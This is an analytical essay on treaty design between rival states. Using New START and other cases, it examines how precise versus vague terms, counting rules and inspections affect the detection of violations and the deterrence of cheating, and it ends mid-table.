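# Precision and flexibility of commitments in agreements between rival states

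## Obligation, precision and delegation in international agreements

Negotiators can word each commitment in an international agreement exactly or loosely. An exact commitment, which lawyers call a rule, fixes in advance what a state may and may not do, for example by capping its number of missiles. A loose commitment, which lawyers call a standard, names a quality of conduct, such as good faith or reasonable care, and someone must later decide what it requires in a particular case. The choice matters a great deal between states that distrust each other, because each wants to know whether the other is complying and usually no court can decide the question.

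The United States and Russia have promised nuclear restraint in both vague and precise terms. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as an example of vague treaty language. The article requires the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, sets numerical limits. Article II gave each side seven years from entry into force to reduce its deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers to a combined total of 700, and the warheads on or counted for them to 1,550 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*). A further limit of 800 includes launchers that are not deployed.

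To judge whether Russia has complied with Article II of New START, American officials compare a count with a limit, so 1,551 warheads is a breach whatever Russia's reasons. To judge compliance with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they have to decide whether failed talks were held in good faith and what makes a measure "effective", with no date or quantity to go by. But Article II has gaps. A state can replace all 1,550 of its warheads with better ones and stay within the ceiling. It can also build a delivery system that the ceilings as worded don't cover because it is neither one of the two listed types of long-range missile nor a heavy bomber. Either step would be awkward to defend under Article VI.

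Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of domestic law, argued that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts and a standard its content only afterwards. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards more to apply. Kaplow treated timing and detail as separate questions. New START illustrates why, since its rules range from short to very detailed. The ceilings are a handful of numbers, but *New START Treaty*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes three tiers of increasing detail, from the treaty text through a protocol to technical annexes.

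The line between rules and standards is not fixed either. *Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky 2003, preliminary draft) places them on a continuum along which both can move. Rules acquire exceptions that call for judgment, and standards become more precise as judges apply them to successive cases. If nobody has the authority to decide cases, however, a phrase like "good faith" can remain as open to interpretation after decades as it was at signature.

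### The three dimensions

Abbott and colleagues, political scientists and international lawyers, built the framework that much of this subject relies on. They use "legalization" for the degree to which an international arrangement has the features of law, and they measure it by obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. They deliberately left compliance out of the definition. Including it would have made it impossible to ask whether legal arrangements produce more compliance.

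**Obligation** is how far international law binds a state to a commitment, as opposed to the state merely declaring an intention. A state that breaks a binding promise is legally responsible whether or not its officials meant to break it, and the injured state can demand reparation. If that fails, the injured state can take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing an equivalent concession. Under a non-binding text, it has only political remedies. Many commitments fall between the two. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for instance, need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether binding form changes conduct much when no strong court can enforce it. They observe only that states take great care over whether a commitment is binding, which suggests that governments believe it matters.

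**Precision** is how exactly the text specifies what conduct states must, may or must not engage in. The authors grade it in five steps, from most to least precise:

1. determinate rules, with only narrow issues of interpretation;
2. substantial but limited issues of interpretation;
3. broad areas of discretion;
4. standards, which have meaning only with reference to specific situations;
5. terms under which nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

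New START's ceilings belong at or near the top of the scale. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty belongs somewhere in the lower three steps, but "The Concept of Legalization" does not say which. It lists the article among provisions that create broad discretion, and says many such provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. It also concedes that precision can be measured only roughly, though later researchers have tried counting vague words from lists. The order of the steps is also open to doubt. A ban on reckless driving is a standard, which puts it on step four, but courts apply it every day with fair consistency. A step-three clause that no court applies may well be less predictable, even though it ranks as more precise. The scale combines when a term gets its content with how much discretion it leaves, which Kaplow treated separately.

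A precise rule can still be lenient, as an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer shows. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles an hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" will bring them down to 40, while a limit of 55 will not slow them at all. Similarly, a precise ceiling on warheads would have no effect if it were set above what both sides had planned to build.

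For most commitments between states, however, the authors expect loose wording to let each state interpret the text in its own interest. Domestic law can use phrases like "due care" because courts decide what they mean in each case. Between states, the government whose conduct is in question usually decides what the text requires, a practice known as self-interpretation, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

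**Third-party delegation** is the authority that states give to a court, commission or secretariat to interpret, monitor or add to their agreement. At the low end the parties bargain, and at the high end a court issues binding judgments. The degree of delegation determines who benefits from vague wording. The founders of the European Economic Community banned price-fixing agreements by name and then, because they could not foresee every abuse, added a general ban on agreements that distort competition. This vaguer provision enlarged the power of the European Court, which had authority to interpret it. Without such a court, the same wording would have given member states more freedom. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, American negotiators pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime because they wanted to limit the court's authority.

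Writers on artificial intelligence use "delegation" differently, to mean handing a decision, or the power to act on it, from people to an AI system. This kind of delegation takes place inside a state or a firm and need not involve an outside body. If two governments agreed that only a human being may order a nuclear launch, and each remained sole judge of its own compliance, they would have restricted AI delegation without delegating anything to a third party.

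### Eight combinations

Scoring each dimension as simply high or low gives eight possible types of arrangement. Abbott and colleagues set them out roughly from most to least legalized, with examples for each:

| Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | European Economic Community competition rules |
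| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention of 1985 |
| Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act of 1975 |
| Low | Low | Low | Balance of power |

The protection of the ozone layer shows how an arrangement can move from one type to another when only its precision changes. The 1985 Vienna Convention bound states legally, but mostly in general language. Two years later, states added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits but still gave no significant authority to an outside body.

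The table classes US–Soviet arms control treaties with the Montreal Protocol as high in obligation and precision and low in delegation. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water fits the same description. The Helsinki Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe differs in obligation. Its signatories signalled that it was not legally binding by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. Its precision is less clear. It is rated high in the table, which allows only high or low, but is described in the accompanying text as "moderately precise".

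Cold War spheres of influence are in the table's bottom row with the balance of power, as largely tacit understandings with imprecise terms. Dealings between the Cold War blocs therefore appear in three rows, where obligation and precision vary but delegation is always low. The examples were chosen to illustrate types rather than sampled, so this pattern may not hold more generally. Still, it raises a doubt about the order of the rows, which gives obligation the most weight and precision the least. That order makes sense for comparing a trade court with a development bank. But where delegation is always low, the terms themselves have to settle questions that a court would otherwise decide, and the paper itself calls precision and elaboration "especially significant" at the international level.

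They also warn against reading the table as a ranking of merit. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues (2000), in their *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the framework, likewise deny that more legalization is better or inevitable. They saw arms control agreements becoming more precise and the rules on armed intervention becoming less precise, and cited NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia as a recent example.

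Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to “Legalization”*, called the three-part definition "unnecessarily narrow". They argue that law exists in the practices and beliefs of societies, so studying its influence requires looking at legitimacy and custom as well as the form of a text. This seems right about influence, and Abbott and colleagues concede some of it when they note that even non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states expect of one another. The criticism is less damaging to the narrower task of describing what two governments have written down and who may interpret it, for which the three dimensions are good tools.

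### Rival states

Here, two states are rivals when each gains from the other's restraint, each fears that the other will cheat, and they have no common authority to appeal to. They need not be hostile. Without the fear of cheating, they face only a coordination problem, such as choosing a technical standard, which every state is content to follow as long as the others do. Members of the World Trade Organization may compete fiercely, but they are not rivals in this sense because a panel can rule on their disputes. If neither state gains from the other's restraint, they have nothing to negotiate. States are partly responsible for the lack of a common authority, because they can use only the formal dispute procedures they have accepted.

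Bodansky points out that a state will prefer a rule, which constrains more, if it is thinking mainly of the other side's conduct, and a standard, which it can apply in its own favor, if it is thinking mainly of its own. In an agreement between equals, each rival has both concerns about the same wording. Neither can hold the other to tight wording and keep loose wording for itself unless the text treats the two sides differently.

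### Vagueness, ambiguity, silence and formal flexibility

People often call a treaty "vague" or "flexible" when they mean one of four different things. A hypothetical arms treaty helps distinguish them.

A treaty term is vague when its borders are unclear. If a treaty lets each side keep "a small number of bombers", five is a small number and five thousand is not, but honest readers will disagree about some numbers in between, and no further fact about the bombers will settle the disagreement.

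A limit of "100 bombers and missiles" gives an exact number but is ambiguous, because it could mean 100 in all or 100 of each. A state with 100 bombers and 100 missiles would have twice its allowance on the first reading and comply on the second. Garner, who writes on legal usage for the *ABA Journal*, regards ambiguity as a disease of legal drafting, while vague words such as "prompt" and "reasonable" are often useful because they cover a broad range of cases. Diplomats do not always avoid ambiguity. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) examines intentional ambiguity in Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 and which observers at first took as a sign of new unity.

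Suppose a treaty reads "100 bombers and 100 missiles, counted separately", and one side builds a fleet of armed drones. The treaty is silent on drones, a problem to which exact rules are prone. Bodansky's domestic example is a ban on cars in a park, which doesn't cover motorcycles even though they are equally objectionable. Drafters can fix an ambiguity with a word or two, but silence requires a new provision. To remove vagueness, the parties have to settle a question they may have left open on purpose.

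Formal flexibility is room to adjust that the parties create by a clause, for example on expiry, escape, amendment or withdrawal. Unlike the other kinds of flexibility, it does not depend on loose wording. In the framework of Abbott and colleagues, an escape clause lowers obligation and may leave precision unchanged. A text can therefore be both precise and flexible, as New START was. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. On 3 February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed, the parties extended it by five years, to 5 February 2026, according to NTI. The warhead ceiling stayed at 1,550 throughout, so the parties could reconsider whether to keep a ceiling without having to argue about what it was.

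The clauses that supply this flexibility can themselves be exact, like an expiry date, or vague, like the usual withdrawal clause in an arms control treaty. Abbott and colleagues note that most such treaties repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its "supreme interests" in jeopardy. The withdrawing state alone judges whether that has happened. The drafters still meant the clause as a restraint, because states might otherwise have claimed a right to leave unconditionally.

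## How precise terms help rivals detect and answer violations

A state that cannot take its rival to court has to notice a breach, judge it and answer it alone. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, starts from the premise that international law, like other political institutions, "must be self-enforcing", meaning that the parties follow the rules because they believe that doing so is in their interest. For a government tempted to cheat, much of that interest depends on how it expects the other side to respond. The threat of a response deters cheating only if the response follows cheating more reliably than it follows compliance, since a government that expects punishment either way may as well cheat.

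### From an act to a response

Suppose that, under the hypothetical treaty allowing each side "a small number of bombers", one side has 90 and buys 20 more. The other side photographs the airfields and counts 110. It must then decide whether the treaty allows that many, and whether to let the matter go, protest, buy bombers of its own or leave the treaty.

Exact wording helps most in deciding whether what a rival has done is a violation. If a treaty limits each side to 100 bombers, a government that photographs 110 of its rival's bombers has found a breach. If the treaty instead allows "a small number" of bombers, the government still has to decide whether 110 is a small number.

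When a treaty's wording is vague, a government may treat a rival's lawful conduct as a breach or accept a breach as lawful. The same government can easily make both mistakes over the life of the treaty, because its willingness to allege a breach can change. If it badly wants a summit next month, for example, it may overlook bombers that it would have denounced a year earlier.

Precise terms also make accidental violations less likely, because officials know exactly where the limit lies. Negotiators can choose to limit things that the other side can see, though checking them may take inspections, which expose other secrets. Exact terms make it easier to respond to a violation. If the limit is 100 bombers and a state finds that its rival has 110, it can buy ten more itself, and both sides will understand why. If the agreement had allowed only "a small number" of bombers and the rival honestly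 believed that 110 qualified, it would see that purchase as an unprovoked breach and might respond in turn.

Research on military alliances suggests how much precise terms can change what counts as a violation. Earlier scholars asked only whether an ally fought alongside its partner, and by that test about a quarter of alliances were reliable in wartime. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked the treaties for what each ally had promised to do and in which circumstances, and found that states had honored their alliances about three-quarters of the time. Many of the apparent deserters had never promised to fight in the war in question. Allies are not rivals, and these scholars had no stake in the answer, but comparing the same conduct with specific terms eliminated most of the apparent violations.

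### A condition for restraint

A simple repeated game makes the argument more exact. It resembles the cartel model in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), in which firms can see the market price but not how much the others are selling. A low price may mean that a firm is cheating or that demand is weak. Rival states with an arms treaty face a similar problem when they see something that might be a violation.

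Two states have agreed to restrain themselves in every period, say a year. While both comply, each receives a surplus *s* per period over what it would have without the agreement. A state that cheats gains an extra *g* in that period. Each state values a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient states. At the end of each period, both states see the same signal, either quiet or an alarm. An alarm occurs with probability α (the false-alarm rate) if both have complied and β (the detection rate) if one has cheated. After an alarm, the agreement breaks down permanently and neither state gets anything more from it.

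Let V be what the agreement is worth to a state that complies, at the start of a period. The state receives *s* now. With probability 1 − α there is no alarm, and the agreement is worth V again next period. So

V = s + δ(1 − α)V, which gives V = s / (1 − δ(1 − α)).

A state that cheats once and then goes back to complying receives s + g now, but the agreement survives with probability 1 − β only. It will therefore prefer to comply if

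s + δ(1 − α)V ≥ s + g + δ(1 − β)V.

Cancelling *s* and collecting the terms in V leaves δ(β − α)V ≥ g. With the value of V put in, the condition for restraint is

δ(β − α)s / (1 − δ(1 − α)) ≥ g.

The left-hand side is the loss a state expects from cheating. It equals the amount by which cheating raises the chance of an alarm, multiplied by the discounted value of the agreement that the alarm would destroy. Longer plans of cheating don't need a separate check because, in a game of this kind, if a state never gains by cheating once, it doesn't gain by cheating repeatedly either.

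Suppose s = 1, g = 2 and δ = 0.9, so that a state can gain two years' worth of the agreement's benefits by cheating. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative. In 80 percent of periods, each side sees the other's conduct well enough to judge it. With exact terms, it recognizes every breach it sees and mistakes the lawful conduct it sees for a breach 2.5 percent of the time, so β = 0.8 and α = 0.02. With vague terms, it sees the other's conduct just as often, but it recognizes half of the breaches it sees and mistakes lawful conduct for a breach 25 percent of the time, so β = 0.4 and α = 0.2.

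| Terms | α | β | Value of the agreement (V) | Expected loss from cheating | Restraint holds when g = 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.64 | No |
| Vague, with only detection improved | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | No |
| Vague, with only false alarms reduced | 0.02 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

A state that cheats expects to lose about nine times as much under the exact terms as under the vague ones. Part of the gap arises because cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 78 percentage points under exact terms and by 20 under vague ones. The rest arises because an alarm ends a more valuable agreement when the terms are exact. If neither state cheats, the first false alarm comes after an average of 50 periods under exact terms and five under vague ones. A vague agreement will probably collapse soon anyway, so the threat of losing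 it deters little.

The bottom two rows of the table show that, in this example, reducing false alarms is enough to restore restraint, while doubling the detection rate comes close but is not enough. This is less obvious because discussions of cheating usually focus on catching it. False alarms weaken the link between cheating and punishment, and they also shorten the life of the agreement.

Under the vague terms, the states would cheat even if they cared about the distant future as much as the present. As δ approaches 1, the condition for restraint approaches β/α ≥ 1 + g/s, which here requires an alarm to be at least three times as likely after cheating as after compliance. The vague terms make it only twice as likely. The exact terms make it 40 times as likely, so the states comply for any δ above about 0.73.

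More intelligence-gathering would not be enough to sustain restraint under vague terms. If each side could see everything the other did but still misclassified it at the same rates, the expected loss from cheating would rise only from 0.64 to 0.69. Under exact terms, restraint would hold even if each side could see the other's conduct in only a quarter of periods. This comparison may somewhat understate the value of surveillance, since better photographs may also reduce misclassification, though not when the doubt is about what "small" means.

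The same rates determine how strong the evidence from an alarm is when a government seeks support for its response from allies, legislators or anyone else. If a rival cheats in one period out of ten, the probability that it has cheated, given an alarm, is about 82 percent under the exact terms. Under the vague terms it is about 18 percent, so a skeptical ally can reasonably decline to join sanctions.

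### Where the assumptions matter

Permanent breakdown is a harsh assumption, and real governments often suspend cooperation for a while and then resume it. If an alarm suspends the agreement for T periods, the expected loss from cheating becomes

δ(β − α)(1 − δᵀ)s / (1 − δ + δα(1 − δᵀ)).

The result doesn't depend on assuming that breakdown is permanent. With the exact terms in the example, a four-period suspension is enough to deter cheating, and honest states lose less from a false alarm than they would if breakdown were permanent. With the vague terms, no suspension is long enough, because even permanent breakdown, the heaviest punishment in the model, fails to deter cheating.

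The assumption that both sides see the same signal is more doubtful, and it favors vague terms. Two governments that read "a small number" differently may disagree about whether there has been a signal. One may then withdraw, and the other, which saw no signal, concludes that its rival has abandoned the agreement without cause.

The model also overstates the advantage of exact terms. It gives *s* and *g* the same values under both kinds of wording, even though a rival can see from an exact limit how to get around it. If the treaty limits bombers but not armed drones, a state can buy drones without raising the chance of an alarm. For that conduct β equals α, the left-hand side of the condition is zero, and nothing in the agreement deters it. If both sides do this, the surplus also shrinks. The advantage of exact terms therefore depends on how much of the dangerous conduct the negotiators managed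 to define.

Precise wording also cannot help if one side gains nothing from mutual restraint. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a review of Morrow's book on the laws of war, Posner points out that a state may do better by ignoring a law that puts it at a disadvantage, even if its enemy ignores the law too. In the model, *s* is zero or negative for that state. Posner adds that unclear rules can break cooperation that would have benefited both sides, but that making rules precise in advance is difficult.

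### Evidence from ceasefires and the laws of war

The condition is hard to test directly because governments don't publish the alarms they dismissed. Researchers have instead studied whether the contents of agreements between enemies affect what happens afterwards.

Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, examined how long peace lasted after wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk of war resuming at each point, given that peace has lasted until then. This method can include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, without assuming how long they will last. Fortna controlled for other factors that might make peace easier or harder to keep, such as how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and the relative strength of the two sides. She found that stronger agreements made peace more durable. Demilitarized zones,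 explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions to resolve disputes all affected how long it lasted.

Fortna argues that such measures work by altering incentives, reducing uncertainty about intentions and helping belligerents manage accidents. These effects correspond fairly well to the parts of the repeated game. A demilitarized zone reduces *g*, since an army that has to cross it loses some of the advantage of surprise. It also makes violations easier to identify, because a tank inside the zone is in breach whatever its commander intended, whereas a tank near an ordinary front line may be there for many reasons. A joint commission lets the two sides work out whether a shot was an accident before one of them responds, so fewer false alarms end in war.

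Her results provide much less evidence about the effect of wording alone. A demilitarized zone comes with a line on a map, a physical distance between armies and often someone to watch it, and any of these could account for its effect. A third-party guarantee could strengthen an agreement whose terms were quite vague. But the study does support the wider claim that an agreement between enemies can change their behavior by making violations clearer or less profitable.

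Fortna considered whether strong agreements are only a sign that belligerents already intended to keep the peace. In her book *Peace Time*, she found that states usually invest more in building peace where it is hardest to achieve. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would make the strong ones look less effective than they are.

Werner and Yuen (2005) raised a different objection in *Making and Keeping Peace*. They accepted that rewards and penalties can help former enemies cooperate, but argued that each side can always go back to fighting for better terms, so peace depends on what both expect from another war. In their analysis, ceasefires were more likely to fail when third parties had pressed the belligerents to accept them. This is a problem with *s*, which falls when one side comes to believe it could win more by force. An exact ceasefire line would make the resulting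 attack easier to recognize but might do little to prevent it.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, compared compliance with the laws of war across wars and issues, using data on how each warring state had treated its enemy. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified were more likely to comply than those that had not, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. Joint ratification gives two enemies a standard of conduct that each knows the other has accepted, so the reciprocity finding is relevant to the assumption of a shared signal. But states can jointly ratify a vague text as easily as a precise one, so the finding does not test the effect of precision.

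Morrow also found that issues ranked consistently by compliance, with lower compliance on those that gave individuals more scope for violations. A government can keep its stock of poison gas under central control, but any soldier guarding prisoners can mistreat them. This ranking fits the model, because when a soldier shoots a prisoner, the enemy cannot easily tell whether the government ordered it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that armies have trouble controlling their soldiers and would violate these rules more often even if no enemy ever retaliated. Under either explanation, a limit on large weapons has an advantage over a rule on the treatment of prisoners, because individuals can rarely acquire a weapon such as a bomber without the government's knowledge.

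### Precision and public opinion

In the model, only the rival punishes a cheat, but a government's own citizens may do so too. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, tested this with experiments in two national surveys in the United States. He chose torture as a hard case because many people think national security should come first on that issue. Respondents who were told of a legal commitment against torture were less willing to support its use than those who were not.

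Wallace also varied obligation, precision and third-party delegation, the dimensions that Abbott and colleagues had defined. Opinion depended little on how binding the agreement was, and much more on how precise its rules were and how far it gave enforcement to third parties. The effects varied with respondents' political ideology, in different directions for different designs.

This experiment is the most direct evidence here on precision, because random assignment rules out an unobserved difference between governments as the explanation for both the wording and the outcome. If citizens react more strongly to the breach of a precise rule, breaking one does a government more political harm, which amounts to a smaller *g*. But the experiment measured Americans' attitudes, not the conduct of any state. The respondents also read a neutral description of the rules. In a real dispute, they would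 probably hear from their own government that the text permits what it did, a claim that is easier to make when the text is vague. The effect could therefore be larger outside the survey, or it could vanish if people believe their leaders.

Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the view that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. Citizens who would otherwise object to a breach may object less if they believe the enemy cheated first. A rival whose citizens have no influence over policy faces no such pressure, so between a democracy and an autocracy, public opinion would restrain mainly the democracy.

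### Ambiguity or shallow promises

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that vague wording causes a good deal of non-compliance. They thought governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, since governments help negotiate the terms and can refuse those that do not suit them. Following an established rule also saves officials from weighing the advantages and disadvantages again in each case, and most officials feel some obligation to keep agreements. Chayes and Chayes concluded that calculated cheating is rare, and that most apparent violations come from ambiguous language, from states' inability to do what they promised, or from the time that large social and economic changes take. If that is right, punishment is usually the wrong response, and the parties should clarify the text and help those who are struggling to comply.

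They did not conclude that negotiators should make every treaty as detailed as possible. Detail creates loopholes, and the parties then need a way to revise and interpret the rules over time. The drones exposed the same weakness in the model.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but suggested that this is because states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat and so need more enforcement. If they are right, a good record of compliance with shallow treaties is very weak evidence that deep ones could survive without punishment.

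In the numerical example, vague terms sustain restraint if the gain from cheating is below 0.64, and exact terms do so up to about 5.9. Two governments that understood this would sign vague agreements where the temptation was small and insist on exact ones where it was larger. Exact wording would then let them promise much more than they would have dared to under vague terms. But a scholar who later compared the two groups of agreements might find high compliance in both and wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference. Compliance rates alone are therefore poor evidence for either side of the dispute.

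The repeated game also suggests that the two positions are closer than they look. When the condition for restraint holds, neither state cheats, so every alarm is false, which is roughly how Chayes and Chayes see most apparent violations. Yet the parties still have to respond, as Downs and his colleagues stress, because a state would gain by cheating if alarms had no consequences. If a government stopped reacting because every accusation over many years had turned out to be a misunderstanding, it would remove the reason neither state had cheated. Exact terms reduce the conflict between these positions but don't end it, because the parties can keep the threat of a response while carrying it out less often against innocent conduct.

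Scholars have studied the selection problem closely in monetary affairs. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept a legal duty to keep payments for current transactions free of restrictions tend to impose fewer of them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that much of this difference reflects which states choose to accept the duty. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, compared states that had accepted it with similar states that had not, and still found an effect. Selection therefore seems to be a serious problem, but it may not explain the whole difference. It is uncertain whether the same holds for security, because there are far fewer arms treaties to compare and each has only a few comparable states outside it.

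Ambiguity may not be an independent cause of non-compliance. Negotiators choose the wording, and they may leave it vague because they could not agree or because one of them wanted room to evade the commitment. Their disagreement might have led to non-compliance under any wording, and insisting on exact terms might have prevented an agreement.

### Whether exact terms mobilize opponents at home

Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, argued that exact terms can make agreement harder by changing politics inside each state. They wrote about the world trade regime, which had become steadily more legalized. Steelmakers can't tell whether a government's promise to reduce trade barriers substantially will affect them, but if the government publishes a schedule of tariff cuts that includes steel, they know what they stand to lose and when, which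 gives them good reason to lobby against the cuts. Exporters also learn what they might gain, but Goldstein and Martin worried that better information would mobilize opponents of free trade more than supporters.

They argued that governments should weigh the improvement in compliance that legalization can bring against its political costs. They noted that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the weakly legalized predecessor of the World Trade Organization, had been enough to sustain widespread liberalization. Some of the costs that concerned them came from more binding obligations, so their argument is only partly about precision.

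The argument could carry over to security. Particular military units, manufacturers and towns with bases can tell from an exact ceiling on missiles that they will bear the cuts, which they could not tell from a promise of restraint. The beneficiaries may also be worse organized than in trade. Exporters have a direct financial interest in open markets, but the benefits of avoiding an arms race are spread across the whole population, and few citizens will spend much time lobbying for them.

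Some differences point the other way. A government is usually the only customer for strategic weapons and can compensate a manufacturer with another contract. It can also order its armed forces to comply and keep some details of an agreement secret, whereas a tariff can't be secret because every importer has to pay it. Most importantly, a protectionist industry can ask for a tariff that openly breaks the rules and expect the wider trade agreement to survive, but few arms manufacturers could expect an arms treaty to survive an equally open breach. They have more to gain from opposing the treaty before ratification, or from selling the government whatever the treaty doesn't cover.

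So Goldstein and Martin's argument probably applies better to whether rivals conclude an exact agreement, and how they use its gaps, than to whether they break it. The 1963 test ban, for example, left underground tests lawful. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose support the Kennedy administration needed in the Senate, backed the treaty on condition of several safeguards, including a vigorous program of underground testing.

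## How arms control treaties turn a limit into something countable

A government fears the damage a rival's weapons could do and the concessions the rival could win by threatening to use them. Both depend on how accurate the weapons are, how quickly crews could fire them, how many would survive an attack and what the rival's leaders intend. Satellites cannot photograph most of this, and two hostile governments would be unlikely to agree on a figure that summed it up. Negotiators therefore limit something that the other side can see and count and that they expect to rise and fall with the threat, such as the number of warships, missile silos or bombers.

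The repeated game with a limit of 100 bombers rested on the assumption that both sides could recognize a bomber. In a real treaty, negotiators have to settle which aircraft are bombers, when an unfinished one begins to count, and how many weapons to count for each one. They do much of this with counting rules, which set how an object counts against a limit regardless of what it is carrying or doing.

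### New START's ceilings

New START had three ceilings. The table draws on the treaty text published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and on the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

| Ceiling | What counted | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Each deployed long-range missile and each deployed nuclear-equipped heavy bomber, as one | Missiles outside launchers |
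| 1,550 warheads | Each re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile, and one warhead per deployed heavy bomber | Warheads and bombs in storage |
| 800 launchers and bombers | Each missile launcher, loaded or empty, and each nuclear-equipped heavy bomber, deployed or not | Spare missiles |

If negotiators had limited only deployed weapons, either side could have kept hundreds of empty launchers and loaded them in a crisis. The ceiling of 800 was meant to make such a sudden expansion, known as breakout, harder. Spare missiles had no ceiling, since a missile without a launcher poses much less of a threat, but the parties had to keep them at specified sites away from the launchers. They also banned systems for rapid reloading.

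To count the warheads on a missile, each side counted re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle can hold only one warhead. Conventional warheads on long-range missiles counted the same as nuclear ones, so neither side had to prove which kind a re-entry vehicle held.

Weapons on bombers were harder to count. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but neither country normally keeps them on board, so counting loaded weapons would have given a total of about zero. The parties instead counted each bomber as one warhead, a figure the Arms Control Association calls arbitrary. In New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critic of the treaty used this rule to question whether it would reduce operational warheads at all. The United States then had 60 nuclear-capable bombers, which would count as 60 warheads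 and leave room for 1,490 on missiles. Fully loaded, the same bombers could carry between 960 and 1,200 weapons. While declaring 1,550 warheads, the country could therefore have had about 2,450 to 2,690 weapons ready for use, which is more than the previous treaty's upper limit of 2,200.

The critic's arithmetic was right, and it shows how much the 1,550 figure depended on the counting convention. A reader who took it for the number of weapons either country could use would be badly misled. But under the rule both governments got the same number, which they could check by counting aircraft. A rule based on how many weapons each bomber was likely to carry in a war would have reflected the threat more accurately, but to apply it the two sides would have had to agree on each other's war plans.

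The drafters also started the count at events that an outsider could observe. Under Article III, a silo began to count when workers first installed and closed its door. A submarine's launchers began to count when the submarine was first launched, and a heavy bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. When crews moved a missile in stages, the first stage counted as the missile. Without such rules, each side could have claimed that a nearly finished weapon was still under construction.

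Rules about location also helped make the limits countable. Deployed missile launchers had to be at missile bases, test launchers at test ranges, and a spare missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between facilities. If a satellite photographed a mobile launcher in a forest far from any declared site, American analysts could treat its location as a sign of a violation without working out what the launcher was for.

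Although New START set an exact ceiling, the two sides could still dispute how many weapons counted toward it. A weapon stopped counting once its owner had eliminated it or converted it to conventional use, and someone had to decide whether the conversion was genuine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), Russia's ambassador in Washington said that year that Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with Russian concerns about U.S. conversion procedures.

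### What an inspector could conclude

The United States and Russia each declared their own forces and checked the other's declaration for mistakes. They kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and notified each other of changes. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it to its destination. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, although it could still shelter weapons from the weather.

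Each side could check the other's declarations through 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the host told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to examine. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could see how many there were.

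Suppose Russia had declared three warheads on a missile and American inspectors had found four. The inspectors would have known that the declaration was false, but not whether Russia had exceeded the limit of 1,550, since its total might still have been well below that. Nor could they have told whether the fourth warhead had been added deliberately or left out of the declaration by clerical error. If they had found three, they would have confirmed only that one entry in the database was correct that day. Inspectors also learned nothing about warheads in storage, which the limit did not cover.

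A few such checks can still deter cheating. A state with 400 deployed missiles might secretly add warheads to some of them while its rival inspects ten missiles a year, chosen at random. If *f* is the share of overloaded missiles, the rival's chance of finding at least one within a year is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰.

| Overloaded missiles, out of 400 | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in three years |
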